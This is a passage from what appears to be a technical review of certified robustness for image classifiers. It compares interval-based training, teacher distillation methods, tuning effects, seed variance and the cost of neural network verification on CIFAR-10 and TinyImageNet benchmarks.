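| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.7% | – | 72.4% |
| | MTL-IBP | 83.5% | 66.0% | 72.6% |
| | MTL-IBP, wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.6% | – | 42.0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 57.2% | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| | MTL-IBP, wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 46.8% | – | 33.2% |
| | MTL-IBP | 41.2% | 27.8% | 30.2% |
| | MTL-IBP, wider | 41.9% | 28.4% | 32.4% |

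At a perturbation size of 2/255, certified networks are less accurate on unperturbed images than ordinary networks, which exceed 95%. Most of this loss comes from making the network robust, since adversarial training alone lowers accuracy to 88.7%. Making the network certifiable lowers it by about five more points, but may not reduce robust accuracy at all, because the ranges for certified networks overlap with the limit for the adversarially trained network. The best certified accuracy is now about six points higher than in 2021.

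At a radius of 8/255, the networks themselves limit certified accuracy, since even a perfect verifier could certify at most 36.8% of the images. Ordinary accuracy is also 16 points below that of the adversarially trained network. The comparison would look worse with larger adversarially trained networks, because the widest 34-layer network in the 2020 study by Wu, Chen and colleagues kept 56.4% accuracy under a PGD attack at this radius.

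Interval training reached 35.0% certified accuracy at 8/255 in 2021, and the best ReLU network in these 2026 papers reaches 35.8%. SortNet reached 40.4% in 2022, so this slow progress does not reflect a general limit on certification. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this radius, and notes that extra generated images improve SortNet's result further.

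### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two studies from 2026 use an adversarially trained network as a teacher for a certifiable student, a technique called distillation.

The first, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, introduces CC-Dist, in which the teacher and student are both CNN-7 networks. The student minimises the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty that grows with the distance between the values in its last hidden layer and those in the teacher's. CC-Dist uses the teacher's values for the unaltered image and, for the student, a mixture of the values for an attacked image and the interval bounds, with the same α as in the main loss.

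A complete verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images for the teacher at 2/255 and none at 8/255. On the same images, the student's certified accuracy was 64.4% at 2/255 and 35.8% at 8/255. The next table compares six training runs with a teacher and six without. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Ordinary, no teacher | Ordinary, teacher | Certified, no teacher | Certified, teacher |
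|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% | 81.6% | 63.5 ± 0.3% | 64.4 ± 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1% | 55.2% | 34.9 ± 0.4% | 35.1 ± 0.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3% | 43.9% | 26.5 ± 0.2% | 27.6 ± 0.2% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.4% | 28.6% | 13.6 ± 0.2% | 14.1 ± 0.2% |

The teacher raised ordinary accuracy in every test and certified accuracy at the small radii, but it made no clear difference to certified accuracy at 8/255. Teachers without adversarial training worked less well. A more accurate teacher did not always help. On TinyImageNet, an 18-layer residual teacher was almost four points more accurate than the CNN-7 teacher, but its student's certified accuracy was 1.3 points lower.

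The second study, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduces AD-CERT, which uses only the teacher's final class probabilities. The student learns to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered image. A separate interval loss, again with weight α, makes the student certifiable.

The teacher's probabilities set a finite target for the gaps between the student's scores, whereas the usual loss keeps falling as those gaps grow. If a teacher gives "cat" a probability of 90% and "dog" 9%, the target gap between the student's scores for them is ln 10, or about 2.3. Having a finite target may make the loss smoother.

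AD-CERT reached 65.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.8% at 8/255 and 28.2% on TinyImageNet. Its ordinary accuracy was lower than CC-Dist's in all three tests.

The AD-CERT study trained AD-CERT and CC-Dist with the same teacher and settings, and AD-CERT reached 65.2% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 59.8% for CC-Dist. But those settings were chosen for AD-CERT. CC-Dist had reached 64.6% in its own study, only 0.6 points below AD-CERT. The two setups differed mainly in the teacher, so the choice of teacher may matter more than the choice between these methods.

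### Tuning can matter as much as the method

Most papers compare one network per method, although every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for each method's Pareto front, tuning interval training, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with 300 trials per benchmark. They used fast, incomplete certifiers to guide the search, then verified a selection of the best networks with α,β-CROWN.

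Nearly every published result was worse than some network on the new fronts. CROWN-IBP, an older method, made some of the largest gains. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its ordinary accuracy was almost six points higher than in the best published results. Later papers had dropped its gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified loss, and restoring this shift was important.

On TinyImageNet, better settings raised both the ordinary and the certified accuracy of MTL-IBP by about two points. The teacher in CC-Dist raised ordinary accuracy by 2.6 points and certified accuracy by 1.2. A new method can therefore seem to make gains that its predecessor could have made with more tuning.

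The fronts also show that no method is best for every purpose. At the small radii, SABR was generally better for ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy. At 8/255, the combined front included networks from all four methods, including plain interval training, which dates from 2018. Tuning often failed to raise certified accuracy at this radius, so poor settings do not explain the stall.

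Kaulen and colleagues and the CC-Dist researchers chose their settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues instead set aside a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images for this, every resulting front was worse. Part of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on.

### Random seeds

Training involves chance, so two runs with identical settings produce different networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed. They ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

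The networks' accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. At radius 0.007, α,β-CROWN proved an average of 54.3% of the images robust, but the standard deviation across seeds was 28.9 points. On a second dataset, for detecting frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points.

Le and Cao compared these figures with 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest gains in those papers ranged from 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that such gains are probably unconvincing.

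That conclusion goes too far for certified training, because it came from networks that had only ordinary training. Ordinary training does nothing to make a network easy to verify, so whether it is depends largely on chance. The six runs in the CC-Dist study give a better estimate of the variation under certified training. Their confidence intervals imply a standard deviation across runs of about half a point or less. The eight-point lead of MTL-IBP over interval training at 2/255 is therefore too large to be due to the choice of seed.

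Variation between runs could explain most of the differences between recent records at 8/255. MTL-IBP, CC-Dist and AD-CERT have published certified accuracies of 35.4%, 35.5% and 35.8%. The CC-Dist figure comes from the first of six runs, which averaged 35.1%.

Choosing the best seed is not a reliable remedy either. Le and Cao split their test images into two halves and checked whether the same networks did well on both. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.31 on the Mars images. With only 50 images in each half, chance may explain part of the low correlation.

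### Verification becomes the bottleneck

α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images across the six networks in the 2026 competition report. At 1,000 seconds each, these undecided images took about 35 days of computing. The wider CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 had the highest share of them, 14.3%, so it may be more robust than the standard network despite its lower certified accuracy.

Kaulen turned these networks into a competition benchmark called Challenging Certified Training. It has ten images for each network: two that α,β-CROWN had decided within 10 seconds, two that took it 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that it had not decided at all. These are the results of the four best tools:

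| Tool | Proved robust | Found a counterexample | Solved, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |

α,β-CROWN also won the competition overall. It solved fewer of these images than the 42 it had decided beforehand, but the competition's six-hour limit per benchmark allows an average of only six minutes per image. Proofs separated the tools more than counterexamples did. A tool called SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but proved no image robust.

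The competition report calls complete verification "a major computational bottleneck" for further progress, because better training has little practical value if proving the guarantees takes too much computation. Better networks can also take longer to verify. In the CC-Dist study, adding a teacher raised the estimated time to verify the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 from about 20 hours to 30, and for TinyImageNet from 45 hours to 77.

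Training methods can be compared using shorter verification time limits. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the Pareto fronts unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, this reduced the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend aiming for networks that are quick to verify rather than extending time limits to certify a few more images. But a shorter limit does not help a user who needs a certificate for a difficult image.

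A certificate also depends on the verifier being correct. In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems and gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while NeuralSAT solved 2,637 and gave 94 such answers. Both tools made errors on a benchmark designed to test soundness, which includes networks with counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find.

### The architectures behind the records

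The leading interval-based results all come from CNN-7 or a wider version of it. Both networks use the initialisation that Shi and colleagues designed for interval training, and batch normalisation after every layer except the last. In the 2026 competition report, the wider version had higher ordinary accuracy in all three tests but higher certified accuracy only on TinyImageNet.

Researchers have tested deeper architectures less thoroughly, partly because verifiers do not always support them. With CC-Dist, an 18-layer residual network reached 74.0% ordinary and 53.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The certified figure is well below CNN-7's 64.6%, but it comes from CROWN alone, because the study's complete verifier could not handle the residual network. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from the architecture.

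Transformers are further behind. The competition's benchmark for image transformers uses networks with two or three layers, which its designers kept small because transformers are hard to verify. These networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the benchmark tests their robustness at a radius of only 1/255.
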